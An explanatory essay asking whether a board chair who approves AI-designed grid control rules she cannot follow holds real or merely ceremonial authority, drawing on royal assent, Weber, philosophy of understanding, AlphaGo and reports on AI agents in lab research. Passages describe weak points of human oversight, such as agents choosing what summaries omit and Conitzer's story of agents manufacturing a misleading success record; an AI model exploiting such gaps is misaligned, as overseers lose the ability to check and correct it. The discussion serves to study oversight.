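# Whether human authority requires understanding the decisions it approves

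## Approving a decision one does not understand

Human approval is one of the most common safeguards that companies and lawmakers place on AI systems. A person reviews what the system has prepared, such as a plan, a change to a computer program or a research result, and it goes ahead only if she agrees. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find this safeguard recommended in fields from healthcare to business software, and in the European Union's AI Act. It is much harder to say what her agreement amounts to when she cannot follow the proposal than when she can. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps with little direction, put more and more people in the position of approving what they cannot follow.

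In a hypothetical case, the board of an electricity grid operator meets to approve new control rules. In the seconds after a failure, before anyone can react, such rules determine which batteries discharge, which lines open, and which customers lose power so that the rest can keep it. A group of AI agents designed the new rules over several weeks by testing variants in a simulator, and the same agents wrote the two-page explanation given to the board. According to the explanation, when supply falls short, the new rules cut off small blocks of customers sooner than the present rules do, which makes a wide blackout less likely.

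Every board member has read the explanation and found it clear, but none can follow the design, which consists of several thousand interacting settings. Some years ago the board approved the present rules, which the operator's own engineers had written, and most members could not follow those either. Under the company's articles, new control rules take effect only with the board's consent, and the chair is about to call the vote.

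### Who holds what position

The grid operator is the principal, the person or body in whose name and for whose purposes someone makes a decision. The agent is whoever prepares or carries out the decision for the principal. Lawyers and economists used the word "agent" for human representatives long before computer scientists adopted it, and it covers both the engineers who wrote the old rules and the AI systems that wrote the new ones. The approver is the human whose consent a proposal formally needs before it takes effect. Every board member with a vote is an approver, but since each has to make up her own mind, it is simplest to consider just one, the chair.

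One person can be both principal and approver. Someone who asks a coding agent to change her own program and then clicks to allow each step is both, and Mitchell and colleagues treat this double role as normal for people who use AI agents. The chair's case differs because she consents on behalf of a company, and most of the people who will sit in the dark if the rules fail are not present.

An approver has genuine authority if her judgement can settle whether a decision goes ahead, and ceremonial authority if the rules require her consent but her judgement makes no difference to what happens. The two can look identical from outside, with the same agenda item, signature and line in the minutes. To tell them apart, one has to ask what would have happened if she had judged otherwise.

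### Royal assent

Royal assent in Britain is the standard example of consent that the law requires but that decides nothing. A bill passed by both Houses of Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. No monarch has refused since 1708, when Queen Anne withheld assent from a bill on the Scottish militia, and even she did so on her ministers' advice. The power to refuse lapsed by convention, not by statute. A convention is a settled practice that everyone involved treats as binding, though no court would enforce it.

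Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, gave the classic account of the arrangement in *The English Constitution* (1867). He divided the institutions of government into the dignified parts, which win and keep the people's reverence, and the efficient parts, by which the constitution "in fact, works and rules". The chief dignified part was the monarchy, and the chief efficient part was the cabinet, a committee that Parliament in effect chose and could dismiss. To illustrate the monarch's position on legislation, Bagehot wrote that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if the two Houses sent it to her.

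An authority that has always consented may still have real power. Parliament might have spent three centuries sending up only bills it expected the monarch to like, in which case the power to refuse would have shaped the law without being used. We can tell that royal assent decides nothing because monarchs have given it despite their own doubts. George V seriously considered refusing the Irish Home Rule Bill, which he feared would lead to civil war, but he assented to it in September 1914. Similarly, a board that has never rejected a proposal may approve whatever it receives, or its engineers may know what it would reject and not propose it.

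Bagehot thought the dignified parts were useful because they gave the government a standing with the public that the efficient parts could draw on. He also said the monarch had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, so a monarch with no say at the moment of assent might still influence a bill while ministers were drafting it. Similarly, an approver's signature may reassure customers and regulators even if it doesn't affect the decision, and an approver may change a proposal by asking questions months before the vote.

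*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), named by analogy with "greenwashing", criticises this kind of reassurance. It argues that people who sell and describe AI systems use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety without disclosing what the human does. It advises anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for it, and to suspect humanwashing where the effect is not evident. This is close to a test for ceremonial authority, but looser, since an effect can be real and hard to see, as with the engineers who anticipate their board. Humanwashing is also less candid than the monarch's ceremonial role. Anyone who studies British government soon learns that the monarch does not choose the laws, whereas a customer who hears that a human approved the grid's control rules will probably assume that the human could have caught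 a mistake.

### Three questions about refusing

Consent matters only if refusal is possible, and "possible" can mean several things.

One is legal permission to refuse. The chair has it, because the company's articles require the board's consent but don't oblige the board to give it.

Another is power, meaning whether her refusal would hold. That depends on facts outside the boardroom. If the operator had already dismissed the engineers who maintain the present rules, a vote against the new ones would leave the grid with no rules that anyone could keep running, and the board would have to vote again within the month and approve the new rules. In the invented case the present rules still work and the engineers are still there, so if the board says no, the new rules do not take effect.

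The remaining question is whether the approver can tell when to refuse. Suppose the agents had produced a slightly different design, with a flaw that causes the blackout the rules exist to prevent, but only when a heatwave coincides with the loss of one particular line. The accompanying two pages might read exactly as they do now, and the chair would have the same reasons to vote yes. Unless something else differed, such as a failed test or a doubtful engineer, she would approve the flawed design as readily as the sound one.

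She could vote against everything she cannot follow. That would use her power fully, but the company would lose the sound designs along with the flawed ones.

A king may read a bill closely, take advice on it, correctly conclude that it is bad, and still sign it. A proposal's merits can influence whether it is approved only if they affect the approver's opinion and that opinion affects the outcome. In royal assent, the monarch's opinion does not affect the outcome. At the grid operator, the chair's opinion does, but it is doubtful whether the merits of the design affect that opinion. Royal assent therefore shows that understanding is not sufficient for genuine authority, but it leaves open whether understanding is necessary. The dispute about AI agents is over whether an approver who is free and strong enough to refuse has any real authority if she cannot tell when she should.

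Much public discussion of human control is only about whether a person must give permission or can stop the machine. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the presence of an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. To approve an agent's steps well, they explain, a person would have to assess each decision as an expert in the task, foresee unintended results, and keep track of the agent's plan, its goals and what it has already done. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they allow. Fatigue is a serious problem for someone supervising a coding agent all afternoon, but the chair would have her problem even if she were well rested. She cannot follow the design, although she has only one item on the agenda and as long as she likes to read it.

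Some approvers are better placed to understand what they approve. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Straits Times column on the history of people working with automated machines, says Amazon has reportedly required junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on changes they made with AI help. A senior engineer can usually read the code, given time. The column also warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no control. It asserts this rather than demonstrating it, but the boardroom case shows how it could happen. The operator's engineers might check the new rules less carefully because they expect the board to have the last word.

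### How much work AI agents already prepare

The most detailed public figures on work that AI agents do and humans oversee come from the companies that build the agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is a level on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. At this level, the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At the next level up, the AI works with no human involved, and Anthropic placed none of the work it measured there.

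In about a quarter of that work, a person oversees something she mostly did not do. She may still understand it, as a researcher may follow every line of an experiment that Claude ran for her. The 26 percent measures who did the work, not how well the supervisor understood it. Human attention does seem to be thinly spread, judging by other numbers from the same release. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A separate system flagged some 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

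In the same month, OpenAI explicitly distinguished human work from machine work. "People still set our research priorities," OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states, and people also judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. According to the company's data, agents seldom did high-level planning but did a great deal of other work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents' total had still been below the humans'. OpenAI's statement concerns who has the authority to decide. The people who make these decisions may or may not be able to follow the results they rely on.

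Later figures from Anthropic suggest that human input is the scarce resource. In Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company says agents' working hours first exceeded those of its human staff in March 2026, and that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, decisions, feedback or approval. Such waits give a company reason to want its people to approve faster.

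Anthropic and OpenAI made all of these measurements on their own staff, using their own methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such metrics. In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separately reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR assessed the pace of progress and did not audit the 26 percent figure.

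Outsiders cannot fully check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He also cited METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

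People disagree about whether someone who approves a proposal without understanding it has real authority over it. Some hold that this authority is only ceremonial, regardless of the powers granted in the company's articles. Others hold that principals have always relied on experts whose work they could not follow, that they were right to do so, and that their authority was no less genuine for it.

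## What an approver might understand

The chair of the grid operator's board can say roughly what the new control rules are for, but she cannot follow the several thousand settings that make them up. Whether she understands the decision depends on what understanding is and on which part of the decision is in question. People on both sides of this dispute often talk as if an approver either understands a decision or doesn't, which leaves out cases like hers.

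### Understanding a subject and understanding why

Knowledge can consist of isolated facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who knows that it is raining but knows very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding involves seeing how things connect, and is usually harder to acquire.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin. On her account, a person who understands a topic is committed to "a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information that is grounded in fact". The commitment must also respond to reasons and evidence, and it must enable the person to draw nontrivial inferences, argue about the topic and perhaps act. A printout of every setting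 would not be enough for the chair to understand the system, because she would have comprehensive information but see no links in it. Believing a conspiracy theory would not count as understanding either, because the theory's claims are linked but have little grounding in fact.

Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, distinguishes this "objectual" understanding, whose object is a whole subject matter, from the kind of understanding that a single sentence can express. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig similarly finds objectual understanding wherever "understand" takes a subject matter as its object, as in "she understands grid control". For Kvanvig, its core is a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or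 objectual?*, argues that objectual understanding reduces to understanding explanations. The board need not settle this, because on either view a member who cannot say how any part of the design depends on any other does not understand the design.

Kvanvig also thinks that understanding can come about by luck. He imagines a dyslexic reader whose misreadings of an error-filled history of the Comanche miraculously turn every error into a truth. The reader ends up with accurate information and sees how it fits together, so Kvanvig says the reader understands the subject. Other philosophers, including Duncan Pritchard, reply that an accurate grasp counts as understanding only if it comes from a reliable source. Whoever is right, an accurate grasp gained by luck would not help the chair tell when to refuse, because she would also have voted for a flawed design if it had been explained as convincingly.

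The most practical account is by Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford. *Understanding Why* (2016) lists six things that people can do, in the right circumstances, if they understand why something is so. Suppose the new rules cut off the harbour district first one evening because the line that feeds it is closest to overloading. If the chair understands why, she can follow an engineer's explanation and give her own. She can conclude that the harbour will lose power if she is told only about the line, and she can identify the line as the reason if she is told only that the harbour lost power. The other two abilities are to make the same inferences, in both directions, about a similar case, such as an overloaded line to the university.

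Handling a similar case is the most demanding, because nobody can memorise every answer in advance. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, compares such a person's understanding to a map with movable values, on which she can change one part and anticipate what will happen to the others. These accounts can be combined to define understanding as grasping how the parts of a matter fit together well enough to explain it, draw inferences from it and say what would change it.

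Some philosophers think a person can understand something without being able to explain it. Elgin (2020), in *Replies*, borrows an example from Peter Lipton about someone who uses an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, to show why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. If that person can also show what would happen if Mercury were further from the sun, Elgin sees no reason to deny that they understand, even if they can't put it into words. A control-room operator might understand the grid in this way. This kind of understanding would be less useful to a board, which has to give its reasons to customers and regulators.

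### What can pass for understanding

An honest engineer could tell the chair that the new rules make a wide blackout less likely. If that is true and the engineer is in a position to know, the chair now knows it too, but she may not understand it. Pritchard gives the example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. This person knows the cause, but we would expect her to keep asking questions until she saw how the moon's pull makes the water rise and fall.

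Being able to repeat an explanation is not enough either. Hills points out that a person can accept, on someone else's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how that duty makes giving right. The chair could tell a journalist that cutting off small blocks early prevents wide blackouts. If the journalist asked whether this still works when the batteries are empty, the chair could not answer by repeating the explanation.

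A person can also understand an explanation well without understanding the thing it explains. Elgin discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches the theory of evolution competently but doesn't accept it. In Elgin's view, the teacher understands the theory as a literary scholar understands *Paradise Lost*, but does not understand how the diversity of life came about. Elgin adds that even a true explanation gives no understanding of the phenomenon to someone who has no reason to think it true. The chair might be able to answer any question about the agents' two pages and still not understand the control rules, either because the pages describe them wrongly or because she has no reason to believe the pages.

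Finally, an approver can feel that they understand a decision without understanding it. The board members found the explanation clear, and people easily mistake clarity for understanding. Carl Hempel, who wrote the classic work on scientific explanation, warned that a bad explanation can resolve someone's puzzlement as well as a good one. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken.

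### Five things the chair could understand

An approver can understand what a decision does, how it will affect the things she cares about, what the alternatives were, why the agent chose this one, and how reliable the agent is. She can understand any of these without the others.

The chair understands in outline that the decision will make small blocks of customers lose power sooner in a shortage than they do now. She cannot say what the control system would do if a particular line failed on a particular evening, because that depends on the settings.

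She could know much more about what the rules will mean for the public. Suppose the agents gave her a table showing which streets would have lost power, and for how long, in each of the last ten major failures under both sets of rules. She could judge whether having fewer long outages justified a few more short ones, even if she didn't know how the settings produced those results. A control engineer who could read every setting might judge this less well if he didn't know that one of the small blocks contained a dialysis clinic.

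The chair knows the alternative of keeping the present rules well, but she doesn't know which other variants the agents tried in the simulator. One of them might have protected homes more and factories less. She could also ask whether the operator should change its control rules or should instead buy more batteries or pay factories to switch off in a shortage. Barrett and colleagues call this wider question frame selection, and treat it as a condition on everything else a decision-maker understands. Someone can fully understand a proposal and its safety case and still have answered the wrong question. A board may be better at judging this wider question than at anything else on the list, because doing so requires no knowledge of the settings.

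The question "Why this one?" can have a short answer that the chair can use. Suppose the agents ranked their variants by the total electricity customers went without in 10,000 simulated failures, and proposed the variant with the lowest total. The chair can understand that criterion without understanding the design. She can also find a fault in it, because it would rank a variant that left one small district without power for two days above one that spread a slightly larger loss across the city. She would still not know how these settings achieve the low total, and she would be relying on the agents' word that this was how they chose.

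An approver might also understand how reliable the proposer is. A board member could know that a team's last forty designs all worked as promised without having read any of them. If she voted yes for that reason, she would be deferring, which means accepting a proposal because of who made it, without assessing the reasons for it herself. Deference is warranted when the person who defers can give good grounds for it, such as a checked record of success. Barrett and colleagues count warranted deference as a form of understanding, provided the decision-maker also grasps how the part she takes on trust fits into the whole. It seems clearer to say that the board member understands something about the team and takes the design on trust. The chair may have years of experience with the engineers who wrote the present rules, but if the agents have never designed anything for the operator, she could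 understand everything else on the list and still not know how far to trust them.

### Simplifications that are true enough

Everything the chair learned from the two pages is a simplification, and some of it is probably false in detail. Some of the several thousand settings will delay a cut-off or disconnect a large block first. Elgin's work gives a reason to think the chair can still understand something, even though what she believes is not quite true.

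Scientists often understand things through models they know are false. Astronomers calculating orbits may treat each planet as a point with no size, an example from a review of Elgin's *True Enough* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Physicists explain the behaviour of real gases with an ideal gas that doesn't exist. Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they can give more understanding than an accurate description, because they remove details that would hide how the important factors are related. A complete list of settings would be more accurate than the two pages, but the chair would learn less from it.

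Elgin distinguishes believing a statement from accepting it, and she doesn't claim that anyone should believe falsehoods. To accept a statement is to be willing and able to use it in reasoning or action when trying to find something out. Scientists may use a simplified model where its inaccuracies don't matter, and they know that it is simplified. The board may not know that the two pages are simplified. If the agents present a simplification as the plain truth, the chair won't know to rely on it only where its inaccuracies don't matter.

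Several philosophers reject Elgin's view. A review in the journal *Mind*, *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), argues that she mishandles how false claims contribute to science, which is the basis of her case. *The truth about better understanding?* defends the rival view that understanding consists strictly of truths, and argues that this view can also account for idealised models. Insa Lawler suggests that it can do so because people extract the true content from a model and leave the false parts behind. Elgin, replying to Lawler, doubts that people can do this, since the model may be their only reason to believe what they extracted. The dispute matters less to the chair than to philosophers, because she would need to know where the two pages go wrong whether she wanted to extract their truths or to use them only where their errors are harmless.

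Whether a simplification is true enough depends on its purpose. Treating a planet as a point works for calculating its orbit but not for explaining tides, which arise because the moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. For a board, a reasonable standard is that a simplification is true enough if correcting it would not change how members ought to vote, given what they care about. By this standard, the statement that the new rules cut off small blocks sooner could be true enough despite many exceptions, but not if one of them was the flaw that appears only when a heatwave coincides with the loss of one particular line.

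Simplifications that are harmless separately can also do harm together. In Elgin's example from physics, one model treats the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid and another treats it as having a rigid shell. Each is useful for some purposes, but a nucleus that was both would make no sense. Suppose the first of the agents' two pages describes heatwaves and assumes every line is working, while the second describes the loss of a line and assumes ordinary weather. Each page might be true enough for its own topic, but a reader who combined them would miss the one situation in which the flawed design fails, which is the loss of a line during a heatwave.

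The chair cannot apply the standard herself. Only someone who knows the missing details can tell that they would not change her vote, and in this case only the agents know them. The agents also decided what to leave out. Her confidence that the two pages are true enough therefore rests on what she knows about the agents' reliability, or on a check by somebody else.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On its 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Go players generally believed at the time that playing so far from the edge gave the opponent too much territory along the side. The move astonished professional commentators, and some at first thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and later the match,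 by four games to one.

Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Suppose the rules had required his consent to each move. He would have understood completely what the decision did, since it put a stone on a point he could see, and he could have listed the alternatives, including the moves a professional would have expected. But he could not have said why this move was better or whether it brought a win closer, which was what he cared about. He could have said truthfully that the program's calculations rated it highest, but that would have told him almost nothing about the position. He did know something about the program's reliability, since it had beaten the European champion 5–0 the previous autumn and Lee the day before.

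The example shows that someone can understand the whole content of a choice and have no idea why it was made. The chair's equivalent would be a request to disconnect the harbour district now, with no explanation she could follow. She also has two difficulties that Huang would not have had: board members can disagree about whose power matters most, and years may pass before a failure tests the rules. In Go, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and the players know the result within hours.

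AlphaGo also played the rest of the game itself. In the internet forum post *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species*, Hart imagines a chess player who may ask a computer for the best move once per game. She plays it, reaches a position too intricate for her, and loses. The advice was correct but useful only to someone who could follow it up. An approver in this position needs either some understanding of what comes next or an agent that will stay to handle it. If the new rules produced strange results one night and the agents were no longer available, the board would have to decide whether to suspend rules it could not understand.

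### Options that human concepts do not fit

Huang could at least have seen what he was approving. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people could lose even that ability. He considers an AI system as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. It would probably have options that we could not have thought of and that our concepts fit badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts.

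In one of his stories, the humans discover that a fungus is killing the colony, so they pick up infected ants and move them away. The ants have no concept of infectious disease but can recognise what is happening, so this is their move 37. In another story, the humans feel satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them immediately. Nobody could explain this to the ants, even afterwards, because ants have no way to grasp what an anteater farm is.

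The ants could not meaningfully consent to the farms, because they could not conceive of what they were consenting to, the alternatives or the reasons. Conitzer doesn't discuss the humans' track record, but his story suggests that it would mislead the ants too. Ants that could count would see anteaters arrive and humans kill nearly all of them, but would not know that the humans had bred the anteaters. They could mistake the killings for evidence that the humans were reliable, because a track record is only evidence of reliability if whoever keeps it can tell what counts as a success.

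In the story about the fungus, Conitzer considers a rule that humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. The rule allows the humans to move infected ants but forbids them to develop an antifungal treatment, and many of the colonies collapse. A board that votes against everything it cannot understand does similar harm by rejecting useful proposals.

Conitzer acknowledges that his argument depends on the comparison with ants. He suspects that many researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one that far exceeds us in only some abilities. He also doubts that anyone can be confident that people could, with enough time and help, learn to understand whatever matters. His evidence is that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its discovery. But physicists can use quantum theory to make predictions, work out what would happen if conditions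 changed, and build working devices. By Elgin's and Hills's standards, that is a good deal of understanding, so the example is weak evidence that anything is permanently beyond human concepts.

Unlike ants, people can acquire new concepts. A town council in 1850 had no concept of alternating-current frequency, and later councils learned as much about it as they needed. But learning takes time, and a board has to vote by a set date. If the chair would need five years of study to understand what a proposal does, she will not understand it at next month's meeting, even though she could eventually.

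## The argument that approval without understanding is ceremonial

The chair of the grid operator's board may refuse the new control rules, and they do not take effect if the board refuses them. One can still argue from three premises that her approval is ceremonial.

1. A person has authority over a decision only if her judgement of it can settle whether it goes ahead.
2. She can judge it only if she understands it well enough to tell when she should refuse it.
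3. An approver who cannot follow a decision does not understand it that well.

It follows that an approver who cannot follow a decision has only ceremonial authority over it.

The word "judge" can mean either to rule on something or to assess it. If the chair decided her vote by tossing a coin, she would rule on the control rules without assessing them, and her vote would still count. If "judge" means "rule on", premise 1 is easy to accept but premise 2 is false, because anybody can rule on anything. The argument works only if "judge" means "assess" in both premises, which makes premise 1 a stronger claim than it first seems.

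A chair who decided by coin toss would affect events more than a monarch who gives royal assent, because the chair might block a sound design. They belong together in this argument because neither one's decision depends on the merits of the proposal.

### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 is familiar in democratic theory. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont opposes reforms that would have citizens defer blindly to experts or to small panels chosen by lot. She argues that people who simply have to accept what others decide do not govern themselves, even if the decisions are good. She cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny's distinction between correspondence and influence. A decision corresponds to someone's judgement if it matches what she would have chosen, but she influences it only if her choice helped to bring it about. If the agents' design were exactly the one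 the chair would have picked after years of study, she would have correspondence, but premise 1 requires influence.

The idea behind premise 3, that people without expert knowledge lose control of those who have it, is at least a century old. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that a political "master" always faces trained officials as a "dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true of a parliament, an elected president, an absolute monarch or the people themselves. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but according to Weber the officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas.

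Frederick's difficulty differed somewhat from the chair's. He knew what he wanted and could not get his officials to do it, whereas her board can keep the present rules just by voting no. Weber's remarks on secrecy are closer to her case. He wrote that officials hide their knowledge and intentions as far as they can, and prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and therefore powerless. Even if the agents have no such motive, the chair is in a similar position, because everything she knows about the design comes from the two pages they wrote.

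Weber did not think that being indispensable was enough to give people power. He pointed out that if it were, slaves would have been powerful in every economy that depended on slave labour. So the fact that the agents did all the design work does not by itself show that the board has lost control of it.

The nearest source for premise 2 is John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit what people can do within it. He argues that a legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. He models this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if some group reliably reached better outcomes,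 that would not entitle it to rule, because the people it ruled might be unable to grasp and accept the reasons for its decisions.

Danaher uses Amazon's "chaotic storage" system to illustrate the problem. The system puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side and workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. They know that the purpose is efficiency, but nobody could keep track of the locations. Danaher says that if the state used such a system to exercise power over citizens, knowing its general purpose would not be enough. Citizens would have to be able to examine and challenge the factors that produced the results, though they wouldn't need to understand every detail.

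The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) places a corresponding duty on whoever holds power to explain their decisions. An explanation, in his sense, gives an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding of a decision, such as why a bank refused someone credit. Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Tshilidzi Marwala (2026), in *Rational Opacity*, makes a similar demand on behalf of people denied a loan, a benefit or parole. In his view, even the decision with the best statistical record behind it can be an injustice if nobody can give reasons for it, challenge it or take responsibility for it.

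These three writers are mostly concerned with the people a decision affects, whereas the argument about ceremonial approval concerns the person who approves the decision. For example, an independent engineer might explain the control rules fully to the city's customers while the chair still couldn't follow them. The three also make claims about legitimacy, meaning whether it is right to impose a decision on people. Premise 2 needs separate support because it is about what an approver is able to do.

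### Measuring whether an approver can tell

Measuring how well an approver tells sound proposals from unsound ones makes Premise 2 more exact. Her discrimination is the share of sound proposals she accepts minus the share of unsound proposals she accepts. It is 1 if she accepts every sound proposal and refuses every unsound one, and 0 if she accepts both kinds at the same rate. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index and use it to rate medical tests.

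In an invented example, two approvers each receive the same 100 proposals, 90 sound and 10 unsound. Approver A accepts all of them. Approver B refuses 6 of the unsound proposals, but also 5 of the sound ones.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Unsound proposals accepted | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Discrimination | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.94 − 0.40 = about 0.54 |
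| Correct verdicts | 90 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

Counting correct verdicts almost hides the difference between A and B. A gets 90 right without reading anything, because most proposals are sound. Counting refusals would also mislead. Someone who refused 11 proposals at random would refuse as many as B, but on average only about one of the 11 would be unsound, and her discrimination would average zero. An approver who understood none of the proposals and therefore refused them all would score exactly zero.

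Discrimination measures whether a proposal's merits affect the verdict, not whether the approver is worth having. If refusing a sound proposal does as much harm as accepting an unsound one, B prevents six harms and causes five. If refusing a sound proposal does twice as much harm, the company is better off with A. For a grid operator, one flawed design might black out a city, while refusing a sound one usually means keeping rules that already work, so the chair should want to be like B.

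In these terms, premise 2 is the claim that an approver's discrimination will be zero or close to it unless she understands what she is approving. We cannot tell from the arithmetic whether that is true, because the figures do not include how B discriminates.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

B might do it by understanding the proposals. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had people with an unusually deep understanding of a question judge an AI agent's work on it. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave the main question of each paper to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers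 then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of prediction model no longer resembles the data it learned from. The authors scored the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

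Much of what a layperson could have seen was impressive. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything to make a result look better. But the agent working on the detection question tried a handful of signals from inside the prediction model, found that none helped, and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Anyone can recognise the fallacy once Nguyen has named it, but it takes knowledge of the subject to see how many other signals the agent could have tried.

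If the authors had accepted whatever came back, as Approver A does, both papers would have counted as successes. They rejected both because they understood the work. However, the experiment cannot measure how well they distinguish sound papers from unsound ones, because it included no sound papers. A reviewer who rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers that the agents consulted, and it applies equally to the human reviewers.

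The authors also knew that AI agents had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But their reviews suggest they weren't only defending that approach. Both praised the literature surveys and thought the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and the persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. Two papers is a small sample, but the authors named faults specific enough for other experts to check.

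### A right to refuse

A patient may refuse an operation without understanding how the surgeon would perform it, and the surgeon must not operate even if her reason is poor. Nobody would call her authority over her own body ceremonial. This suggests that premise 1 is wrong, because authority is a right that doesn't depend on skill.

Philosophers often define authority this way. David Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that, on this definition, a state has authority if it has the power to create duties by requiring or forbidding things. The definition does not mention skill. The board has authority over the control rules because the company's articles give it that power. If it votes no, the engineers have a duty to leave the present rules in place, whatever the members' reasons.

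Some philosophers tie authority to performance. Joseph Raz held that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying her directives than by deciding for himself. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that this fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. For example, most people would say that a decision about roads belonged to the town council even if the council was somewhat worse at planning them than a firm of engineers.

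A human decision may also be desirable for reasons other than accuracy. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) argues that people sentenced to life in prison or refused cover for a treatment that could save their lives deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for them, even if experts would agree with everything an AI system decided. A judge could appreciate that without following the calculations behind a recommended sentence, but not without understanding what the sentence would mean for the prisoner. Susienka's view therefore still requires an approver to understand something. For example, a chair who did not know that one of the small blocks contained a dialysis clinic would not appreciate what was at stake in cutting it off.

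The objection defeats the claims that the chair's vote is invalid and that the company may ignore it because she can't read the settings. But it does not show that her vote protects anyone. Premise 1 concerns a narrower kind of authority, in which the holder's assessment helps distinguish sound decisions from flawed ones, and a person can have the right to refuse without having that authority. The patient example is persuasive partly because the patient is deciding about her own body. The chair votes on behalf of customers who will lose power if the design is bad, and her right to refuse does little for them if she would approve a flawed design as readily as a sound one.

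### Judging by signs

Premise 2 is more vulnerable, because people can often tell that something is wrong with a proposal they do not understand. Weber described how rulers did this as government became more specialised. They surrounded themselves with councils in which the responsible experts submitted written positions, other members gave reasoned votes, and the ruler approved or rejected the result. A ruler who was increasingly a dilettante could therefore use other experts to keep any one of them in check. Weber also thought that a constitutional king often influenced the administration more than an absolute monarch did, because he learned from public criticism what his officials would not tell him.

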